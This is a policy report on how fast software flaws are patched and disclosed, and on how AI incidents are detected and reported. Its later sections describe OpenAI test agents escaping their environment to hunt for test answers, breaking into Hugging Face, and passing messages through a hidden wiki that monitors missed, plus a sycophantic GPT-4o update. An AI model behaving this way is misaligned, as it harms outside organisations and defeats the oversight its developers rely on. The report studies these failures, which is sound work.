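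The bottleneck is easier to remove when one organisation controls every stage. According to Anthropic's May article, companies using its Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference from open source largely to these companies fixing their own code. Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, is another example, and it has staff that a volunteer with the same AI tools would lack. Pesoli and colleagues report that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, and that its system for handling AI findings also removed duplicates, checked patches and fed them into releases.

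There is less evidence on whether AI speeds up the later stages. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) studied security advisories on GitHub, the site where many open-source projects keep their code. Signs of AI tools, such as a note crediting Claude or Copilot, were found in the code changes cited by 469 of 35,774 reviewed advisories. The real number may be higher, since developers do not have to credit AI.

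GitHub reviewed the AI-associated advisories an average of 21.95 days after first publication, compared with 19.45 days for other advisories from the same months. This difference could be due to chance. The average for July 2022 to August 2025 was 35.23 days, but more than half of the improvement came from a change in how advisories reached GitHub. The study therefore provides no sign that AI-associated fixes pass through review faster. It cannot show whether AI helped developers write them faster, because it measures time only from publication.

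A review queue with paid staff and a standard procedure can apparently absorb a large surge in work. By late September, GitHub had reviewed 10,492 advisories for 2026, about three times the annual total from 2023 to 2025, which ranged from 3,376 to 3,693. The average delay for completed advisories did not increase, but the data exclude advisories still waiting for review, so the true delay could be longer. Patches are also harder to review than advisories, because an error in a patch can crash the computers that install it.

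### The cost of haste

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines could not download the fix, and staff had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments. The insurer Parametrix estimated the largest US companies' direct losses at $5.4 billion.

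CrowdStrike's update contained new data for recognising attacks, not a fix for a flaw, and the company sent it to all customers at once to protect them quickly. An automatic check had failed to catch an error in the data. A security patch that a supplier sends out in a hurry could contain a similar error, and a system that installs patches quickly and automatically would spread the damage faster.

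Large batches of fixes increase this risk. Suppose that one fix in 1,000 causes a serious fault. An update with 100 fixes then has about a 10% chance of containing at least one bad fix, and an update with 1,000 has about a 63% chance. If customers cannot install the fixes separately, one bad fix may lead them to delay all the others. AI-written patches will add to the problem if they fail more often than human-written ones, and reduce it if AI gets good enough at testing.

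A staged rollout limits the damage. The supplier sends the update to a small share of machines, waits to see whether they fail, and continues if they don't. CrowdStrike adopted this approach for such updates after the crash. If it had started with 1% of machines and stopped there, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. An hour's wait would probably have been enough, because the machines crashed soon after they received the update. Subtler faults take longer to notice. The fault in Microsoft's January 2026 Windows update took a week to appear on the company's status page, so a one-day trial might have missed it.

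The price of staging is a longer exposure window for everyone who has to wait. Suppose that a supplier tries each update on 1% of machines for a day, that one update in 1,000 would crash every machine, and that a break-in costs ten times as much as a crash. For the other 99%, the wait is worthwhile if the daily chance of a break-in through the unpatched flaw is below this level:

**break-even chance = 0.001 × (1 / 10) = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000**

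Most flaws fall far below this level because attackers never use them. An extra day also adds little when installation often takes weeks. A flaw that criminals are already using at scale may be well above that level, and a full day is a long time to wait when an attacker is as fast as the PaperCut operator. A supplier could still hold the update for an hour, which would catch a failure as obvious as CrowdStrike's, and owners of exposed systems could disconnect them in the meantime.

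## Do fixed disclosure windows still work?

A supplier that wants to test a fix or release it in stages needs time before attackers learn of the flaw. Under the custom of coordinated disclosure, the flaw stays secret during a disclosure window, which ends when a fix exists or a deadline passes. The deadline still gives suppliers a good reason to act, but the secrecy has become much less dependable, because a hint that a flaw exists can now be enough for someone with an AI model to find it overnight.

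Finders set deadlines because a supplier without one can put off a difficult repair indefinitely. PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites, had a flaw that was hard to repair. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that the maintainers had known of it since an outside audit in 2024. Every repair they considered risked breaking other software or creating new problems, and the security team, which works by consensus, could not agree on one. Work stalled and restarted for months. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported that attackers could use the flaw to take over servers. The PHP Foundation, the non-profit that supports the language, made the repair its top priority and released a patch 71 days later. Proof of the danger probably did more than any deadline to speed up the repair, but the two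 years before it show how long a known flaw can go unrepaired when nothing forces a decision.

### The main policies

Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, which sets the best-known window, gives a supplier 90 days from the report of a flaw to release a patch. Google's researchers publish the details 30 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. If there is no patch by day 90, the researchers publish anyway, though a supplier that is nearly ready can ask for up to 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the supplier has 7 days instead of 90, with a possible 3-day extension.

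Anthropic also treats 90 days as the usual period. CERT/CC has traditionally published vulnerabilities after 45 days, whether or not a patch exists. The private mailing list where Linux distributors prepare security updates has long limited secrecy to 14 days. Its members mostly package and test fixes that others have written, which takes less time than writing them.

Fixed disclosure windows worked well for suppliers with paid security staff. Security Magazine quoted Project Zero in 2020 as saying that suppliers resolved 97.7% of its reports within 90 days. Volunteer projects that receive large numbers of AI-found flaws are much worse at meeting these deadlines, as the backlog from Project Glasswing shows.

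Google has since begun to announce its reports earlier. In a trial, Project Zero names the supplier, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw (Willis, 2025). This should help companies that build the affected code into their own products prepare for a fix they would otherwise hear about late. According to iTnews' *Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements*, Willis argued that attackers would gain nothing from the notices because Google withholds technical details, demonstration code and anything else that would materially help someone find the flaw. That assumption was reasonable in 2025 but is harder to defend now that AI can search a whole program quickly.

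### The risk of waiting

During the window, somebody else may find the same flaw. Suppose that others rediscover it at a constant rate h. The chance of at least one rediscovery within a window W is then:

**chance = 1 − exp(−h × W)**

The research organisation RAND estimated in 2017 that, out of a stockpile of secret zero-days, outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% within a year. This gives h = −ln(1 − 0.057) ≈ 0.0587 per year, and for a 90-day window:

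**1 − exp(−0.0587 × 90 / 365) ≈ 1.4%**

The last column of the table shows what would happen if AI had multiplied the rate by ten, a factor chosen only for illustration.

| Window | At RAND's rate | At ten times the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 14 days | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| 45 days | 0.7% | 7.0% |
| 90 days | 1.4% | 13.5% |

At the rediscovery rate RAND estimated, someone who finds a flaw can wait 90 days with little risk that anyone else will find it. At ten times that rate, someone else would find about one flaw in seven before the window closed. That person may be another honest researcher, so the chance of an attack is lower than the chance of rediscovery. But the true rediscovery rate may be higher than RAND's estimate, because RAND could count only rediscoveries that became public, and a spy who finds a useful flaw has good reason to keep it secret.

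Even the higher rate rarely justifies publishing before a patch is ready. Waiting another 14 days adds about two percentage points to the risk, whereas publishing reveals the flaw to every attacker at once. But if finders reason this way every time, they will always grant another extension, and suppliers who expect one have little reason to hurry. To keep deadlines effective, finders therefore have to enforce them even in some cases where doing so causes harm.

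Some evidence suggests that duplicate discoveries have become more common. According to Greig, OpenAI and the security firms Wiz and Trail of Bits also found the PHP flaws while auditing the language. These finds may not have been fully independent. Krazit (2026) writes in *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled* that Calif found the flaws through an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to restricted security models, and that OpenAI and Wiz verified them later. Garrity's 18 flaws, which maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them, are further evidence of overlap. Neither case is enough to estimate h, which would require a large set of secret flaws and a record of how long each stayed secret and who else found it.

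A constant rate also poorly describes how people use AI. When a better model comes out, many people will run it on the same popular programs in the same few weeks. A rumour about a single program can likewise lead many people to examine it at once.

### When a rumour is enough

In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the compiler for the OCaml language, reported that attempts to exploit a security flaw reached his website within about ten minutes of developers sharing a fix for public discussion (quoted in Willison, 2026). Until then, a project could reasonably take a week or two to release such a fix.

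Madhavapeddy then found that an attacker would not have needed to see the fix. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes him as writing that his own AI agents could find the exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about", well before the public patch. Claude Fable refused the task, so he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro. Willison, a software developer, relays Madhavapeddy's conclusion that open-source embargoes appear incompatible with this speed, and adds that communities need new processes to stay safe. Schneier, a cryptographer and security writer, makes the broader claim that a rumour is enough for an AI agent to find an exploit.

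One maintainer's experience is limited evidence for such a general claim. Madhavapeddy knows the code well and already knew there was something to find. The early probes suggest that somebody automatically watches public projects for fixes, but not that any of them succeeded.

A second case makes the claim more credible. Chainguard, a company that distributes secured versions of open-source software, was among the firms that learned of the PHP flaws in advance. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, says that on 16 October one of the original researchers told the company only that something was coming in PHP. Barnes (2026) recounts in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that Chainguard found the same issue that night with its own tools, a frontier AI model and a basic prompt. The company received the full details the next day.

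The hint Chainguard received contained little more than the product's name, and Project Zero's public notices now contain about the same. These notices probably help attackers less than the hint helped Chainguard. Everyone assumes that a large product has undiscovered flaws, so a routine notice adds little, while a private tip from a researcher implies that the flaw is serious. For a small project that rarely receives reports, even a routine notice could help attackers.

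The effect of a rumour on the formula is large. Suppose that RAND's rate holds for the first 86 days of a 90-day window, and that a rumour then raises it to one rediscovery every four days, on average, for the last four:

**1 − exp(−(0.0587 × 86 / 365 + 0.25 × 4)) ≈ 64%**

The last four days alone would give a risk of 63%. In this example, nearly all the risk comes from the time between the first rumour and the patch, so the length of the quiet period before the rumour hardly matters.

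### How the PHP embargo broke

The PHP team had planned its release for 22 October, and nearly 100 vendors were preparing for it. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) gives the dates of the repair, which changed 390 files. The first known attempted attack came before the public leak. Moses, on Amazon's security blog, dates it to 17 October, when someone using a commercial anonymising network targeted one of the company's decoy machines.

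| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif reports the flaws | Greig |
| 25 September | Developers open the proposed fix for review | Daubois |
| 16 October | Chainguard hears a hint and finds the flaw that night | Barnes |
| 17 October | First known attack attempt | Moses |
| 19–20 October | Rumours, screenshots and a video spread online | Greig, Daubois |
| 21 October, 07:41 UTC | Chainguard publishes fixed builds | Barnes |
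| 21 October, 14:00 UTC | The PHP team releases the patch and discloses the flaws | Daubois |
| 21 October | Operators take hundreds of sites offline, some before the patch | Greig, Krazit |

Several people broke the embargo, some unintentionally. An anonymous post on the forum Hacker News cited a reliable source. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that the user behind one leak did not know of any restriction. Calif published a demonstration video by mistake. The security firm watchTowr then confirmed that the flaws were real and posted their CVE numbers. The PHP team brought the release forward by a day and says it could not have released sooner because the fix was still being packaged.

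Chainguard's decision to publish more than six hours early divided the people involved. Lorenc says that other vendors had confirmed attacks, that disclosure guidelines allow early release in that situation, and that anyone could use the fixed builds. Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member, replies that the vendors had seen only failed attempts. The Foundation adds that attackers could study the fix while every other PHP user was still waiting for it. Barnes sides with the Foundation, arguing that somebody is always probing, so embargoes would be useless if the first probe ended them.

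Barnes's argument is persuasive for ordinary probing. An attempt to exploit the undisclosed flaw is stronger evidence that outsiders know about it, and Amazon later found one made four days before disclosure. The vendors would have had less trouble if they had agreed beforehand what evidence ends an embargo and who decides. Instead, one company decided, and about 100 others had to adjust within hours.

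The attempt Amazon reported gives the flaws a time-to-exploit of −4 days if attempts count. If only successes count, the figure may well be positive, since the Foundation knew of no working exploit at the time of release. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) suggests that the early attacker either stole the details or found the flaws independently. Theft would call for a tighter embargo and independent discovery for a shorter one, but the public evidence does not settle which happened.

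Whittaker also argues that the embargo largely worked. The biggest web hosts received fixes early, and the mass break-ins that many people expected did not follow at once. Luck played a part, because the flaws were hard to exploit. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that mass activity began shortly after the patches came out. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, had reported 24 compromised firewalls by 28 October. The secrecy therefore seems to have protected users for most of the 71 days but failed in the last few.

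*AI Speeds Software Bug Discovery, Narrowing Defenders’ Patch Window* (EconoTimes, 2026, relaying Reuters) reports that some operators took their sites offline because they judged they could not install the patch before attackers arrived. The Dutch government and the European Patent Office were among those affected. Many other operators had no official patch to install, because PHP's developers no longer maintain versions older than 8.2. The malware-scanning service VirusTotal found that at least 758,000 of 5.1 million internet addresses with PHP were running discontinued versions. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of all vulnerable systems might never receive a patch.

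### Shorter windows

A shorter window leaves less time for rediscovery and leaks, but it does not make the repair easier. If Calif had applied a 45-day limit, it would have published the PHP flaws on 25 September, the day the developers opened their proposed fix for review. Every PHP site would then have faced publicly known, unpatched flaws for 26 days. The patch was released on day 71, well within the usual 90-day window, so that deadline did not cause the problem.

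Much of the burden of shorter disclosure windows would fall on volunteer maintainers. In comments that Willison quotes, Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, says he received about 20 security reports in the project's first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. About three quarters of the reports contain something that needs attention, so he cannot ignore them, and tighter deadlines would not give him more time to work on them.

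Money would help here more than a new rule. PHP is far better known than rclone, yet Whittaker notes that its bug reports are rising while its number of contributors stays about the same. The PHP Foundation (2026) relies on an outside grant for part of its security work, and Constantin (2026) reports in *A structural failure* that the foundation wants the companies that run on PHP to pay for security. Shorter windows are easier to justify for those companies' own products, since the companies can hire people to meet the deadlines.

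A disclosure window could also shorten only when the danger rises, as Project Zero's does once attacks begin. The PHP case suggests that a credible leak should also shorten the window. For that to work, the fix would have to be finished some days before the planned release, and the PHP team's was not quite ready that early.

### Smaller embargo groups

Each organisation that learns of a flaw is another possible source of a leak. If each has an independent 0.5% chance of leaking, a group of 100 has this chance of at least one leak:

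**1 − (1 − 0.005)^100 ≈ 39%**

The chance of a leak from a group of ten is about 5%. Real leaks are not independent, but a small group is still clearly less risky than a company with thousands of staff.

A vendor can also reduce the risk of a leak by shortening the private notice it gives before disclosure. In April 2026 cPanel, which makes software for managing web hosting, gave providers private notice and a patch about 27 hours before the details became public, according to R-fx Networks. This left little time for the details to leak, but it also gave providers little time to protect their customers. Nor could the short notice help against anyone who already knew about the flaw. R-fx Networks found a timestamp that, if genuine, means one attacker knew about it roughly four months before the CVE was published.

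Early notice protects the group but leaves everyone outside it exposed. A large host can update millions of sites before the announcement, while someone who runs a server for a school or a small business learns of the flaw at the same time as the attackers. A group of ten would also have excluded most of the vendors that were packaging the PHP fix, so their users would have waited longer for an update.

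### Unannounced fixes

A supplier can release a fix without mentioning that it concerns security, or can announce the flaw but withhold the details. Either approach protects unpatched systems only until attackers work out the flaw from the patch, and AI now does much of that work quickly.

Users may have little time to install a patch before attackers exploit the flaw it fixes. On 17 July 2026, WordPress released a patch for a flaw that researchers at Searchlight Cyber had found. The researchers published a warning and a tool for checking whether a site was affected, but withheld the full technical details to give defenders a head start. Public exploit code began to appear within hours, and there were reports of mass attacks by 19 July. Project Zero also withholds details for an extra 30 days after a patch so that people can update. The delay may still hold back attackers who lack the skill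 or tools to study a patch, but users should not count on having a month.

A fix released without a warning also misleads operators who install urgent updates first. They would leave it for later while attackers who read the code were already at work. Delays in assigning CVE numbers can accidentally have the same effect. Craig-Wood says GitHub used to assign a number to an rclone flaw in two or three days but now takes three to four weeks, so he releases fixes with the number still pending. An organisation that looks for missing patches by CVE number could overlook these fixes for most of a month. Withholding a warning is harmless to users only when the supplier runs the software itself, as with an online service, and can repair every copy before disclosing the flaw.

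### Simultaneous automatic updates

If every system installed the patch at the moment of disclosure, attackers would gain little from the disclosure. A supplier that controls its own update system can come close to this, but it risks spreading a faulty update as widely as CrowdStrike did. Operators with unusual or heavily customised systems would suffer most from such faults, and they often have the fewest staff to undo the damage.

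PHP has no such system. It reaches users through Linux distributors, hosting companies and other products, each of which has to prepare its own update. To release them all together, the PHP team had to tell nearly 100 vendors in advance, which made a leak more likely. Telling fewer vendors would have lowered that risk but left more users without an update on release day, whatever the length of the disclosure window.

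Temporary filters could protect some of the sites that cannot update in time. The large companies that carry web traffic would block known attacks before they reached the site. Madhavapeddy proposes this, according to a reader's summary on Schneier's blog. Filters would suit a volunteer-run project, because its users could be protected before they installed anything. But they would leave out sites that do not use such a company and make the others more dependent on a few firms. Filters can also miss a variant of the attack, so the site still needs the patch. For some discontinued PHP versions, OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) lists fixes as source code, which an operator has to find, build and install without an automatic update.

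## How quickly are failures of AI systems detected, reported and acted on?

A software supplier often learns of a flaw because somebody reports it, but when an AI system misbehaves during its developer's own tests, there may be nobody outside the company to make a report. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, the models got out of the test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were mainly looking for answers to the test.

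OpenAI began stopping the test less than six hours after a security alert. But the alert came eight days after the models first extracted data from Hugging Face, and at least seven weeks after an OpenAI team saw early signs of trouble. The damage was limited, but *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) notes that it could have been much worse in a hospital or a power grid.

### A timeline of the Hugging Face incident

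OpenAI has published the times of most of the technical events to the minute. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) is less exact, but the company followed it with a detailed report on 27 July, which noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) summarises.

The official response is harder to date. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported that the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose AI, had sent questions to OpenAI. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays the details. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) describes where the matter stood on 6 December. The only evidence of when the Commission first heard from OpenAI is an official's remark in an anonymous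 article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*.

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI |
| 5 July, 19:50 | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage | OpenAI |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Hugging Face's systems first expose internal data to the agents | OpenAI |
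| Unknown, probably by 13 July | Hugging Face detects the intrusion | Hugging Face |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action by the agents, after Hugging Face cuts network access | noze |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, having told the police, without knowing who is responsible | Hugging Face, Booth |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security alert reaches OpenAI | OpenAI |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the test | OpenAI |
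| 20 July | OpenAI finds the link and contacts Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| Unknown, probably 20–21 July | OpenAI informs the Commission | *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its role | OpenAI |
| Unknown, by 14 October | The AI Office sends its questions | Bot Mutiny |
| 6 December | The Commission is still assessing the replies, and a formal investigation could open this month | Stanciuc |

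The estimate of 20–21 July is based on the official's statement that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew. (In Anthropic's case, a recent model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.) If the official is right, OpenAI must have told the Commission in the short time between finding the link and announcing it. The official did not say whether this was a formal incident report or a phone call.

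The Commission was in talks with both companies by 1 August, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). It sent the formal questions only after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. It sent them at most 85 days after OpenAI's public disclosure. By 6 December, 138 days had passed since the disclosure.

### Where the time went

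Detection took longest at OpenAI, even though some of its staff had noticed the problem in late May. The people who led the response to the July outage did not know this. They treated the outage as an ordinary security incident, blocked the access route they knew about and had a rebuilt system online within six hours of opening the incident. This addressed only part of the failure, and the agents were back on the internet 47 hours later.

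OpenAI received the alert on 19 July, six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face ended. The alert concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network, not the intrusion. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. The companies connected the two incidents on 20 July, when they compared notes and found that they were looking at the same stolen credentials.

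Hugging Face was much faster. At most 58 hours passed between the first exposure of data and the agents' last action. In the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, the intruder was inside the network for a median of 14 days before anyone detected it (the "dwell time"). The victim was the first to detect the intrusion in 52% of these cases, and otherwise heard about it from an outsider, such as the police, a security firm or the attacker demanding a ransom.

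OpenAI's own dwell time was 8 days counting from the first exposure of Hugging Face's data, or 54 days counting from the agents' first unintended internet access on 26 May. Both figures are only loosely comparable with Mandiant's, because OpenAI had put the agents in its network itself.

Even 58 hours was too slow to prevent serious access. OpenAI's technical report on the incident found that the agents went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator-level access across several in under 13 hours. According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security tools had picked up signs of the attack, but nobody gave the alerts enough priority or connected them while it was happening. Much of the attack happened over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

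The decision to stop the test also took time, and OpenAI's responders began stopping it 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. Before then, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, at 14:43 and gained full control of one of the underlying machines at 15:59. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If that rule had applied on 19 July, responders would have paused the test at about 12:33, before either event.

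A rule like this is easy to accept for an internal test, where a false alarm wastes some computing time, but it would be harder to apply to a product that millions of people are using. It also takes effect only after an alert. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have raised an alert more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but the company improved its monitors using what it had learned from this incident, so they may do less well on a failure that nobody has seen before.

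### The GPT-4o rollback

An earlier failure at OpenAI shows how much sooner a company can notice a problem when the public sees it too. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them even when their ideas were bad or dangerous. Users complained and posted examples online. By 27 April OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. It began restoring the previous version on 28 April and finished about 24 hours later.

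The whole response therefore took about five days from the start of the release. OpenAI's review, published that May, shows that the response could have started earlier. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The model did well in the company's standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users, and OpenAI went ahead. As with the Hugging Face incident, somebody inside the company had noticed a warning sign before the people in charge acted on it.

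The two cases differ in who could see the failure. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, and a flattering answer is easy to recognise and share. The agents in the 2026 test had no users, and only OpenAI's staff and monitoring tools could detect their actions. User complaints would also be a poor way to detect a subtler fault in a public model, such as slightly worse medical advice.

### Why copies of an open-weight model cannot be recalled

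OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update within days because it ran every copy of the model. ChatGPT users send their messages to the company's servers, so when OpenAI restores the old version there, everyone gets it without installing anything. The rollback could not undo bad advice that people had already followed, but it could stop the model from giving more.

The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version and take down the faulty one, but everyone who has already downloaded the faulty version can keep using it. If people have downloaded 10,000 copies and replace 99% of them, 100 faulty copies remain. Some belong to people who did not hear about the correction, and others probably belong to people who prefer the fault. If the fault is a weak safeguard against misuse, the people it was meant to stop are the most likely to keep the faulty version.

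Shutting down every copy of a model can take time even when one company has them all. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of internal models behind the Hugging Face intrusion. It then found another version from the same family and shut that down on 29 July, nine days after it had linked its models to the intrusion. OpenAI could shut down every copy because they were all on machines it controlled.

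Open-weight models can also help with the response to an incident. Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would usually have taken days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials private. Hugging Face recommends choosing and testing a model for this work before an incident, but does not conclude that hosted models should drop their safeguards. Developers could also help by approving investigators for fuller access in advance.

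### Reporting deadlines

Several laws now require companies to report serious failures to the authorities. The main EU duty for developers of the most capable models, in Article 55 of the AI Act, is to report "without undue delay", with no set number of days (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds specific deadlines. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required reports from makers of digital products since 11 September 2026. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

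| Rule | Who must report | What starts the clock | Deadline for first report | Does it cover internal testing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident (the Article names no exact moment) | Without undue delay | Disputed |
| EU code of practice | Providers that have signed it | Provider learns that its model was involved | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Disputed |
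| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products | Maker learns of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller report | Only if it affects the security of a product on the market |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes, but few incidents qualify |
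| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Developers of frontier models | Developer determines that an incident has occurred | 72 hours | Largely as in California |

OpenAI linked its models to the intrusion on 20 July, so the code's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches would have expired on 25 July. California's 15-day limit would have expired on 4 August, if the incident qualified. Most of the categories in SB 53 require death, injury or a catastrophe, and nobody is known to have been hurt. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe, except in a test designed to provoke that behaviour. Lawyers could argue either way about whether this category covers agents that were taking a hacking test but were not supposed to attack the systems around it.

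The AI Act has a separate reporting duty, in Article 73, for "high-risk" systems such as those used in hiring or medical care. The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on this duty that expressly excludes Article 55. Under Article 73, the time limit for reporting starts when a provider knows of a potentially serious incident and has established that its system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The provider can report before finishing its investigation by sending an incomplete report first and the rest later. The draft guidance also gives organisations that use such a system 24 hours to inform its provider once they identify a serious incident, according to another law firm, Freshfields. That could help providers detect incidents sooner if they do not see how customers use their systems.

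Article 73 may sometimes slow a repair, because a provider must tell the authorities before it changes the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. According to Freshfields, the draft guidance warns about changes such as replacing the components involved and altering log files. A provider that wants to fix a fault immediately therefore has a good reason to report it immediately. The rule should add little delay if a short first report is enough.

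### Does EU law cover a test that goes wrong?

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident. The doubts come from three features of the law.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to models that a company has placed on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never released. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. It defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious harm to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure. The theft of some test answers and credentials may not meet that definition.

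Each point has a reasonable reply. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does sell, also took part in the intrusion, although the test used a version with reduced safeguards. The research exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a test arguably leaves the laboratory when it reaches another company's servers. The code of practice treats a serious cybersecurity breach as a reportable event with its own deadline, but the code cannot extend the Act to models that the Act does not cover, so this last reply depends on the first.

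The Commission has not publicly settled whether it has authority, but it is acting as if it does. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in October that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules", according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI will have a chance to contest that authority if a formal investigation opens. The Commission's strongest argument seems to be the one about GPT-5.6 Sol, because it does not require any claim about unreleased models. That argument would not help with the next incident if it involved only an internal model, and developers often test their most capable models internally for months before release.

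### A deadline cannot speed up detection

Almost all of these clocks start when the company becomes aware of the incident. The total delay is therefore:

**time from failure to report = time to detect + time allowed for reporting**

OpenAI learned of its models' role nine days after the models first obtained data from Hugging Face. Under the code's five-day reporting limit, the authorities might not have heard until 14 days after the failure. A one-day limit would have reduced that delay to 10 days, while detecting the failure within one day would have reduced it to 6 days even with the five-day limit.

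In another incident, in the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, in about 18,000 posts. The Next Web reports that outside researchers discovered this and that none of the monitoring in place had caught it. If detection takes 60 days, cutting a 15-day reporting deadline to one day shortens the total only from 75 days to 61.

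Deadlines can still speed up the stages after detection. OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki for weeks before the company confirmed it on 5 September. OpenAI has since filed a report with the Commission, but the Commission will not say when it received the report. A firm deadline could have prevented such a delay, but it is unclear whether one applied, because the code's deadlines are for incidents that cause measurable harm and nobody has shown that this one did.

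If the reporting deadline runs from when a developer becomes aware of a failure, developers that monitor their models less will tend to face later deadlines. Lawmakers could instead start the clock when the developer should have known. That would give companies a reason to monitor, but it would also lead to arguments about hindsight. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals should have triggered an earlier response, and says this is clear "with the benefit of hindsight". A regulator would have to decide whether the clock started with one team's observation in late May or only with the alert on 19 July.

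## How quickly can laws and regulators respond?

New laws usually take years, far longer than even a slow company takes to install a patch. When OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July 2026, the European Commission could not enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models for another 12 days, though it had proposed the Act more than five years earlier. Regulators can act within days or months if they already have the legal power, an event clearly calls for a response, and they know how to apply a remedy. Even then, a quick decision can take months to have any effect.

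### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

Legal scholars call the gap between fast-moving technology and slow-moving law the pacing problem. Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, brought together lawyers, engineers and ethicists to study it. In his own chapter, Marchant writes that legislatures, agencies and courts had become slower to act over recent decades, just as computing and biology were speeding up. He adds that lawmakers tended to write rules as if technology and knowledge would stand still. The US Congress, for example, tied air-pollution requirements to a particular ozone standard, although the same law told the Environmental Protection Agency to update that standard periodically. Congress might have avoided this problem by adding a sentence about future updates, but not by acting faster.

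The legal scholar Bennett Moses argued in 2007 that the legal system should aim to keep treating technologies fairly as they evolve, which depends more on institutions than on wording. In her view, laws that do not mention any particular technology, a common suggestion, can treat existing technologies fairly but do not work well as technology changes.

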